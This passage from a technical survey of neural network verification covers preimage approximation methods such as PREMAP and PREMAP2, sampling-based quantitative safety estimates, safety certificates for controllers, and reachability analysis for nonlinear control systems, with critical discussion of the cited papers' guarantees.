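A neuron in the first hidden layer receives a weighted sum of the inputs, so the surface $z=0$ is flat. In the parking network, one such split follows the line $0.99x_1+x_2=0.97$. A neuron in a later layer receives the outputs of other ReLUs, and its surface bends wherever one of them switches on or off. In the deeper absolute-value network from the INVPROP example, the second-layer neuron receives $v=|x|-1$. For $x$ in $[-2,2]$, this neuron is active on $[-2,-1]$ and $[1,2]$, which no single linear inequality in $x$ can describe.

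Polytopes have flat sides, so the split must use linear bounds $\underline v(x)\le v(x)\le\overline v(x)$ instead of $v(x)$ itself. In an over-approximation, the active part must contain every input with $v(x)\ge0$, so it keeps the inputs with $\overline v(x)\ge0$. The inactive part keeps those with $\underline v(x)\le0$. In the example, $\overline v(x)=1$ and $\underline v(x)=x-1$ are valid bounds, which makes the active part $[-2,2]$ and the inactive part $[-2,1]$. The parts overlap, but no input is missing. An under-approximation needs the stricter conditions $\underline v(x)\ge0$ and $\overline v(x)\le0$, which can leave a gap between the parts.

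Zhang and colleagues write that any linear function between the two bounds can serve as a shared dividing plane, which would keep the polytopes disjoint. This is safe in the first layer, where both bounds equal the neuron's exact value, but it can fail in later layers. With $x-1$ as the shared plane, the neuron would count as inactive on all of $[-2,1]$. If the network's output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(v)$ and outputs of at least $\tfrac12$ are dangerous, the method would then discard that interval and lose the dangerous inputs in $[-2,-1.5]$. Running the network on an input to check the neuron's sign avoids this, but then linear inequalities alone no longer describe the set.

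### Choosing the neuron

Robustness verifiers usually split the neuron that most improves the bound at the worst point in the region. Zhang and colleagues care about volume, so they choose the neuron that divides the region most evenly. They run a set of random inputs through the network once and count how many make each neuron active. If 9,900 of 10,000 samples activate one neuron and 5,200 activate another, the algorithm splits the second. This takes far less computation than trying every possible split, as the algorithm does when it splits on inputs.

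When a network has few inputs, splitting on inputs usually works better than splitting on neurons. For two of the controllers from the previous section, Cartpole and Dubinsrejoin, the under-approximations show a large difference. Cartpole needed 3 polytopes with input splitting and 106 with neuron splitting, and Dubinsrejoin needed 2 and 226. One input split can stabilise several neurons, whereas a neuron split deals with one. Lunarlander also needed fewer polytopes with input splitting, 36 compared with 134, but took 35 seconds instead of 14 because trying every input coordinate is slow.

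### Carrying the sign to the rest of the network

The 2023 version of the method replaced the relaxation of the split neuron with its exact function and changed nothing else. But fixing one neuron's sign also restricts the values of the others. Finding their new limits exactly would take two linear programs per neuron after every split. The journal version instead accounts for this restriction with a Lagrange multiplier adapted from the verifier described earlier, the β in the name of α,β-CROWN.

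Suppose the substitution from output to input has reached the layer that contains the split neuron $j$, and has produced the lower bound

$$g(x)\;\ge\;a^\top z+b .$$

In the part where $z_j\le0$, the product $\beta z_j$ is zero or negative for any $\beta\ge0$. Adding it can only lower the right-hand side, so

$$g(x)\;\ge\;a^\top z+b+\beta z_j \qquad\text{whenever } z_j\le0 .$$

In the part where $z_j\ge0$, the method subtracts $\beta z_j$ instead. For upper bounds, both signs reverse. The substitution then continues to the input, and gradient descent adjusts every $\beta$ together with the slopes $\alpha$ to improve the estimated volume. Setting $\beta=0$ recovers the old bound.

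Lowering a bound seems an odd way to tighten it. The benefit comes from the earlier layers, where the extra term can cancel something that would otherwise need relaxing. Take

$$g(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(3-|x|)-\mathrm{ReLU}(|x|-1)-\tfrac32\qquad\text{on }[-2,2],$$

where the first layer again computes $|x|$ with two ReLUs. Split on the neuron that receives $|x|-1$, and consider the part where it is inactive. There $g(x)=\tfrac32-|x|$, which is at least $\tfrac12$ because $|x|\le1$. The relaxation, however, only knows that $|x|\le2$, so its lower bound is $-\tfrac12$ and it certifies nothing. With the multiplier, the expression becomes

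$$\tfrac32-|x|+\beta(|x|-1).$$

At $\beta=1$ the two copies of $|x|$ cancel and leave $\tfrac12$, which proves that $g$ is positive throughout this part. If the split neuron is in the first layer, there are no earlier ReLUs to cancel, so $\beta$ can only help indirectly, by tightening the bounds on other hidden neurons.

### Handwritten digits

Zhang and colleagues tested neuron splitting on an MNIST digit, using a classifier with 100 neurons in each hidden layer. In one set of tests, every pixel could change by up to a fixed amount. In the other, the pixels in a small patch could take any value and the rest did not change. They aimed for an under-approximation that covered at least 75% of the correctly classified inputs.

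| Permitted change | Polytopes, without β | With β | Volume ratio, without β | With β | Time, without β | With β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pixels, 0.07 | 247 | 40 | 0.752 | 0.756 | 131 s | 29 s |
| All pixels, 0.08 | 522 | 290 | 0.751 | 0.751 | 306 s | 218 s |
| All pixels, 0.09 | 733 | 563 | 0.165 | 0.751 | 507 s | 366 s |
| 4 × 4 patch, centre | 678 | 678 | 0.382 | 0.427 | 456 s | 514 s |
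| 7 × 7 patch, corner | 7 | 7 | 0.842 | 0.861 | 6.1 s | 6.2 s |
| 8 × 7 patch, corner | 956 | 954 | 0.033 | 0.214 | 489 s | 677 s |

When all pixels could change, $\beta$ made a large difference. It also turned the failure at 0.09 into a success. At 0.06, the algorithm used two polytopes to cover the whole region, with or without $\beta$.

The patches were harder, although they involve far fewer inputs. The result for the 4 × 4 patch fell well short of the target even though only 16 pixels vary. Each of those pixels can range from black to white, which makes many neurons unstable, so the width of the input ranges matters as well as the number of inputs. The difficulty also rises abruptly with patch size. Adding seven pixels to the 7 × 7 corner patch cut the ratio from 0.861 to 0.214. The method can handle larger patches in the corner than in the center, probably because the central pixels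 affect the classification more.

Optimising $\beta$ did not improve the over-approximations in four tests with larger patches. The optimiser almost always left $\beta$ close to 0, the numbers of polytopes and the ratios did not change, and the time rose by 6 to 10 per cent. A benefit is still mathematically possible, since reversing the sign of $g$ in the example above gives an upper bound that $\beta$ tightens. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the objective is nearly flat around $\beta=0$, so gradient descent barely changes $\beta$.

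They did not test this, but the sigmoid in their volume estimate makes it plausible. With a single output constraint, a sample whose upper bound is 10 contributes 0.99995 to the estimate, and lowering that bound to 9 reduces it by less than 0.0001. Upper bounds on the correct class's margin could well be this large for most samples.

### When a good ratio means little

The over-approximation tests aimed for a volume ratio of at most 1.25. For a 10 × 10 patch in the centre, Zhang and colleagues found that the whole perturbation region met this target without any analysis, so the network must classify at least 80 per cent of the region correctly. They lowered the target to 1.1, and PREMAP reached 1.099 with 387 polytopes in 262 seconds.

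How much this result excludes depends on what share of the region is correctly classified, which they do not report. If the share is 80 per cent, the over-approximation covers 88 per cent of the region, so it excludes 12 of the 20 percentage points that are misclassified. If the share is 90 per cent, it covers almost 99 per cent and excludes only about one of the ten. Comparing the excess volume before and after the analysis would be more informative.

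With hundreds of inputs, the ratio can also make a useful result look worthless. The box of perturbations up to 0.07 has $(7/6)^{784}$, or about $3\times10^{52}$, times the volume of the box for 0.06, so a method that certified all of the smaller box and nothing else would score almost zero on the larger one.

Zhang and colleagues estimate these ratios by sampling. With 10,000 random samples from the preimage, a ratio of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.004, whether the network has two inputs or 784. After hundreds of splits, however, each part contains few of the original samples. If 10,000 samples are spread over 563 parts, each part gets 18 on average, which is little information for choosing the next split.

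A more serious problem is that random samples look nothing like an attack. If a neuron again adds up all 784 pixels, and each pixel can change by up to $\varepsilon$, an attacker can shift the sum by $784\varepsilon$. In a random sample, most of the changes cancel, and the sum typically shifts by about $16\varepsilon$. The attacker's shift is 48 standard deviations from the average, too far for any realistic number of random samples to reach. In high dimensions, the volume ratio therefore mostly measures how the approximation handles random noise.

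At a perturbation of 0.04, α,β-CROWN could not decide within its five-minute limit whether the classification was robust. PREMAP took three seconds to produce two polytopes that covered 100 per cent of the region, "up to sampling error". Covering the whole region would prove robustness. But even if all of 10,000 samples fall inside the polytopes, the polytopes could still miss about 0.03 per cent of the volume, and an adversarial input can be a single point, which has no volume. A proof has to check the worst point of every part of the region, as α,β-CROWN was attempting to do.

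### From digits to traffic signs

Anton Björklund, Mykola Zaitsev and Marta Kwiatkowska, who had also worked on PREMAP, extended the method in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*. In the latest version of the paper, they call the extended method PREMAP2. It targets patches on colour photographs, where a sticker or sunlight hides part of a traffic sign.

The most helpful change was a new way to choose which neurons to split. An even split does not indicate how much the bounds will improve, and a perfectly balanced neuron may hardly affect the output. Björklund and colleagues instead estimate the error that a split would remove. On the negative side, the neuron's true output is 0, so any slope in the relaxed bound there is error. One score measures this error at the lowest value the neuron can take, another averages it over the samples with negative values, and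 a third measures the area between the bound and the true output. The first version of the paper compared 12 candidate scores, and the balance rule was among the worst.

They also made the following changes.

- After a split, PREMAP2 tightens the bounds on the other hidden neurons. This gave only a small gain, because the extra computation used up much of the benefit. They suggest switching it off for larger networks.
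- A set of "pre-emptive shortcuts" avoids unnecessary work. In the tests that removed one change at a time, these came second to the new scores.
- PREMAP2 draws new samples inside a part when it needs them. It starts from a point in the polytope that encloses the part, picks a random direction, jumps to a random point along that line and repeats. It then rejects points at which a split neuron has the wrong sign. The tests did not measure the effect of this change separately.

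If every sample falls on one side of a split, the algorithm can also skip the other side. Skipping it leaves an under-approximation valid but slightly smaller. An over-approximation would have to include the whole unsampled side, since dangerous inputs could be there.

PREMAP2 also uses the bootstrap to give confidence intervals for its ratios. The bootstrap redraws from the same samples many times and records how much the estimate varies. This captures ordinary sampling error but cannot account for inputs that no sample came near. If every sample in the preimage lies inside the approximation, so does every redraw, and both ends of the interval equal 1.

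On the small control tasks, PREMAP2 did much better than PREMAP's neuron splitting. For Lunarlander, PREMAP had reached a ratio of 0.49 at its ten-minute limit, while PREMAP2 reached 0.75 in 30 seconds. PREMAP2's over-approximation for Dubinsrejoin took 2 seconds, down from 221. Its under-approximation for the same controller still failed, stopping at 0.47 after ten minutes, although PREMAP had reached 0.75 by splitting on inputs.

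The main experiment used GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign images. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values, which gives 3,072 inputs, and a 6 × 6 patch changes 108 of them. Björklund and colleagues placed patches of random size at random positions and allowed ten minutes for each. They tested a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 300 neurons and a small convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in the image. They also ran ProbSpec, a tool that splits only on inputs.

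| Network | Method | Under-approximations reaching 0.9 | Average time | Over-approximations reaching 1.1 | Hard cases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | PREMAP | 50% | 310 s | 86% | 4% |
| | PREMAP2 | 85% | 109 s | 94% | 61% |
| | ProbSpec | 29% | 396 s | 85% | 0% |
| Convolutional | PREMAP | 36% | 392 s | 89% | 0% |
| | PREMAP2 | 70% | 204 s | 94% | 50% |
| | ProbSpec | 13% | 488 s | 89% | 0% |

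The average times are for the under-approximations. The last column leaves out the over-approximations that needed no splitting. The completion rates imply that roughly 85 to 90 per cent of the over-approximations were of this kind, which is why all three methods seem to do well on over-approximations overall. Most patches do not change the predicted sign, so the whole region is often already within 10 per cent of the preimage's volume. When splitting was needed, PREMAP and ProbSpec almost always failed, and PREMAP2 succeeded about half the time or slightly more often.

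The convolutional network was harder for PREMAP2 even though it has fewer weights than the fully connected one. Its first layer alone has 28,800 neurons, compared with 900 in the whole fully connected network, and PREMAP2 can split on any unstable neuron. It missed the under-approximation target for 30 per cent of the patches on the convolutional network. Patches near the centre of the image, where the sign is, took longer than those near the edge. Both networks are small for computer vision, and Björklund and colleagues leave larger convolutional networks and transformers to future work.

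The patch does not have to be rectangular. One test of PREMAP2 modelled a sunbeam across a stop sign as a triangle of pixels, each of which could take any value between its original brightness and white. At first PREMAP2 certified nothing because the bounds were too loose. Coverage then rose quickly, and later more slowly as the parts became smaller.

A ratio of 0.9 does not certify a sign against an attacker, who can choose a pattern from the part that the under-approximation leaves out. The ratio is more informative about patches that arise by chance, but only if they resemble uniformly random colours, and stickers and sunbeams do not. Björklund and colleagues partly address this by letting users weight some inputs more heavily. For a dark photograph, they gave less weight to patches brighter than the rest of the image.

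Björklund and colleagues also used PREMAP2 to find out which parts of an image matter to a classifier. They moved a 4 × 4 patch across the image and, for each position, used random sampling alone, without bounds, to estimate what share of all possible patches left the prediction unchanged. In a test on images containing one traffic sign and three unrelated pictures, every patch they marked as important by this measure was in the quadrant with the sign. In about a fifth of the images, however, no sampled patch changed the prediction. They then ranked the positions by how long PREMAP2 took to approximate the preimage, assuming that the network is less linear where the approximation takes longer. With this second criterion, the ranking came close to SHAP, the best of the three standard explanation methods they tested, though SHAP took at most a couple of seconds per image.

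## Measuring the share of inputs that are unsafe, 2023 to 2026

A robustness verifier checks whether a network can produce an unsafe output anywhere in a region, so it gives the same result for a network that goes wrong in a tiny corner of the region as for one that goes wrong in half of it. Zhang and colleagues compared a verifier, α,β-CROWN, with a preimage approximation tool, PREMAP, on the pole-balancing controller Cartpole. With the pole's angular velocity between −1.642 and 0, α,β-CROWN took 6.9 seconds to find that the controller does not produce the required action everywhere in the region. PREMAP took 3.6 seconds to find two polytopes in which the controller always produces it. These covered an estimated 94.9 per cent of the inputs that lead to this action, based on sampling.

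That figure is a share of the safe inputs, not of the region. If only 60 per cent of the region were safe, the polytopes would cover 57 per cent of it. A quantitative property refers to the region itself. It consists of an input region $I$, an output set $O$ and a share $p$, and a network satisfies it if

$$\frac{\mathrm{vol}(f_I^{-1}(O))}{\mathrm{vol}(I)}\;\ge\;p .$$

The share equals the probability of a safe output only if every input in the region is equally likely. A controller that gets most of its inputs from a small unsafe part of the region will fail at a rate far higher than that part's share of the volume.

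### Why counting is harder than finding

In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) ask how many inputs in a region violate a safety property. They restrict the inputs to a grid so that the count is finite, then divide the number of violating points by the total number of grid points to get the violation rate. In their example, with two input variables and a spacing of 0.01, 8,951 of 10,201 points violate the property, a rate of 87.7 per cent.

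Their exact algorithm uses an ordinary verifier to check whether a box contains a violation and whether it contains a safe input. A box with no violation counts as safe, and a box with no safe input counts as unsafe. If the box contains both, the algorithm halves it and repeats the checks on each half. Each check is an NP-hard verification problem, and the number of boxes can grow exponentially.

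Marzari and colleagues prove that the counting problem is #P-complete. A problem in NP asks whether a solution exists, such as a choice of true and false values that makes a logical formula true. The corresponding problem in #P asks how many solutions there are. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, since one exists exactly when the count is above zero. A #P-complete problem is in #P, and a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every other problem in #P.

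The proof builds on the one by Katz and colleagues, who turned logical formulas into ReLU networks to show that verification is NP-hard. Marzari and colleagues observe that each solution of the formula corresponds to exactly one violating input. Counting the violating inputs is therefore at least as hard as counting the formula's solutions, which is known to be #P-hard.

Single points have no volume, but a similar construction works for volumes. If a network rounds each of $n$ inputs to 0 or 1 and then evaluates the formula, each solution occupies a cube with volume $2^{-n}$. For the formula "a or b", three of the four quarters of the unit square are solutions, so their area is 0.75. A ReLU network is continuous and cannot round exactly, but it can use a ramp steep enough to keep the total error below half the volume of one cube, so the volume still determines the number of solutions.

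Although the exact share is hard to compute, a rough estimate is easy to get by running the network on a million random inputs and counting the violations. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, the estimate is within 0.17 percentage points of the true share with 99 per cent confidence, however many inputs or neurons the network has. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) reports a time of 0.6 seconds for a million samples on an ACAS Xu aircraft network. But sampling alone proves nothing about an individual input and does not show which parts of the region are unsafe.

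### Estimates from coin flips

CountingProVe, the approximate method in the counting paper, samples violating inputs, cuts the region so that about half of them lie on each side, and flips a coin to decide which side to keep. It repeats this until an exact counter can process the remaining region in a fraction of a second.

After $s$ cuts, each violating input has a $2^{-s}$ chance of still being in the piece. Multiplying the number of violations in the piece by $2^s$ therefore gives the right total on average, even if the cuts were badly placed. CountingProVe divides this estimate by $2^\beta$, so by Markov's inequality the result is too high with probability at most $2^{-\beta}$. The method takes the smallest of $t$ independent estimates, which is too high only if all of them are, so the probability of error is at most $2^{-\beta t}$. With $\beta=0.02$ and $t=350$, this bound is $2^{-7}$,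 or about 0.8 per cent.

Running the method on the safe inputs gives a lower limit on their share, and subtracting that from 1 gives an upper limit on the unsafe share. Marzari and colleagues state 99.2 per cent confidence both for each limit and for the two together, but since either can fail, the guarantee for both is 98.4 per cent.

For one network with two inputs, the exact count took 234 minutes and gave a violation rate of 20.78 per cent. CountingProVe took 42 minutes to place the rate between 19.7 and 22.6 per cent. With five or ten inputs, the exact count did not finish in 24 hours, while CountingProVe took two to five hours.

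Marzari and colleagues also tested an ACAS Xu rule that "clear of conflict" must not get the highest score when an intruder is distant and much slower. Of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, 34 violate this rule. For one network, CountingProVe took four hours to place the violation rate between 2.35 and 5.22 per cent. They convert the lower limit into 23,547 points on a grid with three decimal places. That number fits a grid over two inputs, but ACAS Xu has five, so the same share would be about 24 trillion points. The share is more useful than the count because it does not depend on the grid.

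These intervals are more informative than a single counterexample. However, a million random samples give a much narrower interval in under a second, and both guarantees are probabilistic. CountingProVe therefore has no clear advantage for measuring the share of unsafe inputs.

### How PREMAP checks a quantitative property

To prove that $(I,O,p)$ holds, PREMAP under-approximates the preimage of $O$ with non-overlapping polytopes and adds up their volumes. It returns True if the total is at least $p\times\mathrm{vol}(I)$. Otherwise it splits one part of the region, updates the polytopes and checks the total again. It returns False if the total is still too small after it has split on every unstable neuron, and Unknown if it reaches its iteration limit first. When $I$ is a general polytope, PREMAP works in a box around it and adds the inequalities of $I$ to every polytope.

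Zhang and colleagues claim that the procedure is sound, meaning that the property holds whenever the answer is True. With neuron splitting, they claim that it is also complete, meaning that it never returns Unknown and that the property fails whenever the answer is False. They argue that the polytopes equal the exact preimage once PREMAP has split on every unstable neuron, which assumes no iteration limit. With input splitting, they claim only soundness, because cuts along the coordinates may never match a slanted border between two linear pieces of the network.

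They tested three scenarios with $p=0.9$. In the first, an aircraft is climbing above a descending intruder, so the right advisory is "clear of conflict". PREMAP took 5.6 seconds to find polytopes that cover 90.8 per cent of the region. It reached 90.0 per cent in 12.1 seconds for a Cartpole scenario that calls for a push to the left, and in 429 seconds for a moon lander that is falling fast and should fire its main engine. In all three cases, the network might still choose the wrong action in almost a tenth of the region, which would be far too much for collision avoidance.

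### Over-approximating the unsafe inputs

An over-approximation of the unsafe inputs gives a sound upper bound on the share of a region that is unsafe. Suppose that a region has volume 4 and that a set with volume 1.2 provably contains all its unsafe inputs. Then at most 30 per cent of the region is unsafe, and at least 70 per cent is safe. Zhang and colleagues write that over-approximations cannot verify quantitative properties soundly, because they include inputs outside the true preimage. This is correct for an over-approximation of the safe inputs, which may be much larger than the safe set, but not for an over-approximation of the unsafe inputs.

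Over-approximating the safe inputs can also disprove a property. In the parking example, the initial over-approximation for lot 1 has area 1.39 in a square with area 4, so the network assigns at most 35 per cent of the square to lot 1, and a claim of 40 per cent is false. PREMAP's procedure would return False only after splitting on every unstable neuron.

Ignoring the unsafe set doesn't weaken PREMAP's ability to prove a property. If PREMAP used the bounds behind its under-approximation to over-approximate the unsafe inputs, removing those inputs from the region would leave exactly the same safe set.

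The complement matters more for INVPROP, whose bounds can tighten when the unsafe outputs serve as the constraint. If there are several kinds of unsafe output, the sum of the volumes of their over-approximations is an upper bound on the unsafe volume, although any overlaps make it larger than necessary.

### When the volume is only an estimate

The soundness proof in the appendix assumes that PREMAP returns True only if the polytopes' exact volume reaches the threshold. The procedure, however, calls EstimateVolume, and elsewhere in the paper PREMAP estimates volumes from random samples. Zhang and colleagues describe their guarantees as exact and note that one can compute each polytope's volume separately, but they do not say how they obtained the reported percentages.

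If the volume is estimated from samples, every input in the polytopes is still proven safe, but the share of the region they cover is only an estimate. Suppose they cover 89.9 per cent and the threshold is 90. With 10,000 samples the standard error is 0.3 percentage points, so the estimate reaches the threshold more than a third of the time. PREMAP also checks after every split and stops at the first success, which gives it many chances to stop too early. This risk is greatest for results at the threshold, such as the two of 90.0 per cent. An estimate that is too low can also lead to a wrong False answer.

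Computing the volumes exactly would make the proof valid, and should be feasible for the few inputs in these tests. Another option is to draw new samples after the search has stopped and leave a safety margin. An estimate of 91.9 per cent from 10,000 new samples, or 90.2 per cent from a million, is enough to support a true share of at least 90 per cent with 99.9 per cent confidence.

But anyone who accepts sampling for the volume could run the network on the same samples and measure the safe share directly. That is faster, and it includes safe inputs that the polytopes miss. The polytopes are still useful because they identify particular inputs as safe.

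### Boxes that pass a random test

Marzari and colleagues give up this certainty to save time, but their method, ε-ProVe, still shows where the safe inputs are. It works on a single output, such as the margin of the correct action over a wrong one, which is negative when the network is unsafe. It runs the network on $n$ random inputs from each box, then labels the box safe if every margin is non-negative and unsafe if every margin is negative. Otherwise it halves the box and tests both halves, until the boxes reach a minimum size.

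CROWN's bounds enclose every output the network can produce from a box. The smallest and largest sampled outputs enclose only some of them, so an unsafe input can go unnoticed. A result on tolerance limits that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1942 limits how large the unnoticed part can be. If less than a fraction $R$ of the box is safe, each sample has a probability below $R$ of being safe, and the probability that all $n$ are safe is below $R^n$. To have confidence $\alpha$ in one box, it is enough to take

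$$n\;\ge\;\frac{\ln(1-\alpha)}{\ln R}.$$

With $R=0.995$ and $\alpha=0.999$, this gives 1,379 samples. To make the guarantee hold for $m$ boxes at once, Marzari and colleagues replace $1-\alpha$ with $1-\alpha^{1/m}$. For 10,000 boxes, this raises the number of samples to about 3,220, and they use 3,500. The number of samples does not depend on the number of inputs or neurons, so the test remains practical for large networks.

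They set $m$ to the number of boxes the method returns, but it should count every box the method tests, because any of them could pass by mistake, including those the method would normally split. With their limit of 18 halvings, a run could test up to 524,287 boxes. Setting $m$ to that number requires about 4,000 samples per box, so the error is easy to correct.

The guarantee allows up to 0.5 per cent of each "safe" box to be unsafe. If an unsafe spot fills 0.01 per cent of a box, 3,500 samples miss it about 70 per cent of the time, but an attacker who searches for it could still find it.

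Marzari and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much of the safe set the boxes cover. If the safe set can be divided exactly into boxes with sides at least $k$ times the minimum side length $\varepsilon$, the method's boxes cover at least $((k-2)/k)^d$ of the safe volume, where $d$ is the number of inputs. For $k=10$ and five inputs, that is about a third. But the safe sets of ReLU networks usually have slanted borders, which boxes cannot match exactly. The theorem also requires $1-R$ to be less than the smallest box's share of the region. In the experiments, $1-R$ is 0.5 per cent, while a box after 18 halvings fills only 0.0004 per cent of the region, so the guarantee does not apply.

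The measured coverage was still high. The reference shares in the table come from an exact count for the first network and a million random samples for the other two.

| Network | Inputs | Safe boxes | Share in safe boxes | Reference safe share | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test network | 2 | 335 | 78.50% | 79.1% | 0.4 s |
| Robot navigation | 22 | 545 | 64.72% | 67.59% | 60.6 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 2,462 | 97.47% | 99.25% | 26.9 s |

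The exact count for the first network took almost four hours. In two other tests, ε-ProVe labelled the whole region safe, and a formal verifier confirmed that it was.

The ACAS Xu result looks less precise when compared with the share of inputs that are unsafe. About 0.75 per cent of the region is unsafe, but 2.53 per cent lies outside the safe boxes, more than three times as much. The guarantee also allows 0.5 per cent of the safe boxes' volume to be unsafe, or about 0.49 per cent of the region. In the worst case, nearly two thirds of the unsafe inputs would be in boxes labelled safe.

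### Fewer boxes from a random forest

ε-ProVe cuts boxes in half wherever they contain both kinds of input, so it can return thousands of them. In the 2025 paper on compact preimage bounds, Marzari and colleagues replace the halving with a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each learn from a different random selection of the data. Their method, RF-ProVe, labels 20,000 random inputs by whether the network maps them into the target set. Each tree then learns cuts that separate the two groups. A path through a tree is a series of limits on single inputs, so each of its end points, called leaves, corresponds to a box.

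RF-ProVe takes the leaves whose samples all belong to the preimage. A leaf with few samples may meet this condition by chance, so the method draws $n$ new samples from the leaf's box, with $n$ given by the formula above, and keeps the box only if they all belong to the preimage. It adds boxes from one tree after another until they cover the desired share of the preimage, as estimated by sampling.

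The comparison used the same controllers as the earlier PREMAP experiments. "Wrong inputs" are the share of the returned volume outside the true preimage.

| Controller | Method | Regions | Preimage covered | Wrong inputs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunarlander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
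| | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

On Dubinsrejoin, only RF-ProVe reached the target of 90 per cent, and ε-ProVe ran out of memory. RF-ProVe returned few regions even though its boxes, unlike PREMAP's polytopes, cannot have sloping sides. Without the new samples, 3.4 per cent of the Dubinsrejoin volume was wrong, and RF-ProVe returned 308 boxes.

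The statistical guarantee is weaker than the paper suggests. RF-ProVe's sample numbers correspond to 1,379 per box, which gives 99.9 per cent confidence for each box separately. If a forest proposes 1,024 boxes, the same confidence in all of them together requires about 2,760 samples each. RF-ProVe also skips the new test if a leaf already contains enough training samples, but these are not independent evidence, because RF-ProVe selected the leaf for containing only samples from the preimage. The boxes can also overlap. If several share a large correct region but each has its own small incorrect region, the incorrect regions can make up more than 0.5 per cent of the combined volume, even if the measured error of each box is below that limit.

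RF-ProVe is even less suitable for proving that a starting state is safe. If the target set is unsafe, boxes that cover 90 per cent of its preimage miss a tenth of the dangerous inputs. The boxes are neither an over-approximation nor an under-approximation of the preimage.

### Using unsafe regions for training

Missing some unsafe inputs does less harm during training, as long as a later check can find them. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) trains a network $V$ to mark states from which a given controller stays safe forever. A state is marked if $V(x)\le0$. The marking is correct if every marked state satisfies the safety constraint $h(x)\le0$ and leads to another marked state. A system that starts in a marked state then stays in the marked set, so it never violates the constraint. The title refers to Hamilton–Jacobi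 reachability, a theory in which the ideal $V$ gives the worst constraint violation on the path that starts at $x$.

If $f$ gives the next state under the controller, the states that break these rules are

$$\{x : V(x)\le0 \;\text{ and }\; \max(h(x),V(f(x)))>0\}.$$

The set of states that violate the certificate's conditions is a preimage, and the certificate is valid when this set is empty. Clement and colleagues started from a training method that searches for violations by following gradients, which finds isolated points and can miss whole regions. They replace this search with decision trees like those in RF-ProVe, which enumerate boxes where violations are common. The training program samples states from these boxes, checks each state directly, and adjusts the certificate $V$ to correct the violations it confirms.

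When the search stops finding violations, a mixed-integer program checks the entire state space. If it finds a violation, training continues with that state as a new example. Only this check certifies the result, so a badly placed box wastes samples and a missed region delays the certificate, but neither can make an invalid certificate pass.

The table gives averages over three runs. "Certified" is the share of safe states that the final certificate marks as safe. Each sampled state's safety is judged by simulating 100 steps from it.

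| System | State variables | Certified, gradient search | Certified, enumeration | Time, gradient search | Time, enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 s | 108 s |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 s | 1,287 s |
| Model racing car | 4 | none | 61.6% | timed out | 1,729 s |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 s | 1,970 s |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 s | 1,732 s |

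Enumeration was faster on every system and certified much more of the robot arm's safe states, but the average times are uncertain. For the robot arm, run times with gradient search had a standard deviation of 10,340 seconds, which would fit two runs of about 2,000 seconds and one of about 20,000. A single slow run could therefore account for most of the difference in time. Such a run would also have exceeded the stated limit of 150 minutes, so it is unclear how Clement and colleagues applied the limit.

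Another test replaced the enumerated boxes with random samples from the whole state space. On the robot arm, random samples produced no certificate in 5,000 training steps, while enumeration produced one in about 2,130. With only two state variables, random samples did almost as well, which suggests that the boxes help most when violations are hard to find by chance. For the cart and pole, enumeration certified slightly less than gradient search. Clement and colleagues attribute this to the curved borders of the unsafe set, which boxes fit poorly.

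They then used the racing car's certificate as a safety filter. Before each steering command, the filter predicts the next state. If $V$ does not mark that state as safe, a backup controller takes over. In five simulated runs with obstacles, the normal controller crashed every time and the backup controller crashed four times, but the filtered car never crashed. A one-tenth-scale physical car also steered around six obstacles on a track not used in training. The mathematical guarantee assumes that the verified model exactly predicts the car's motion under the backup controller, but no model of a real car is exact.

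## Nonlinear control systems and combined forward and backward analysis, 2022 to 2026

Most of the backward methods for control loops in the earlier sections assume linear dynamics, with a next state of the form $Ax+Bu+c$, but few vehicles move this way. For example, a car with speed $v$ and heading $\theta$ moves at $v\cos\theta$ along one axis and $v\sin\theta$ along the other, and a linear program cannot contain either term. A proof about such a car therefore has to bound the nonlinear dynamics as well as the network.

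### Enclosing the physics

In their longer paper from 2022, Rober and colleagues did this with OVERT, an algorithm that rewrites each formula until only linear operations and functions of a single variable remain. One way to remove a product, for example, is the identity

$$vw=\tfrac14\big[(v+w)^2-(v-w)^2\big],$$

which needs only squares. OVERT then encloses each one-variable function between upper and lower bounds made of straight pieces. On $[0,1]$, the line $z$ lies above $z^2$ by up to 1/4. Two lines that meet at $z=\tfrac12$ reduce the largest gap to 1/16, but the optimisation problem then needs a binary variable to record which line applies.

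The resulting method, which later work calls HyBReach-MILP, follows the steps of BReach-LP but uses mixed-integer programs instead of linear ones. It encloses the dynamics twice, first over the whole operating region to find a box around the backreachable set, and then over this smaller box with the network included. Binary variables describe the ReLUs exactly, so the error comes from enclosing the dynamics and from putting a box around the result.

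The first box depends on the admissible controls, so the engineer must know their limits in advance. If the limits are loose, the box is hardly smaller than the operating region, and the second enclosure is hardly tighter than the first. Limits that are too narrow are worse, because they may exclude a control that the network produces and so leave a dangerous state out of the box.

Rober and colleagues tested the method on the ground robot that has to avoid the square $[-1,1]^2$, this time with a network that chose a speed and a heading. None of the nine backward sets touched the starting region, which proves that the robot is safe for nine steps. The sets unexpectedly drifted away to the right of the obstacle, whereas those for the linear robot had stayed close to it. Some states on the right must therefore lead back into the obstacle, although the training formula moves the robot from left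 to right.

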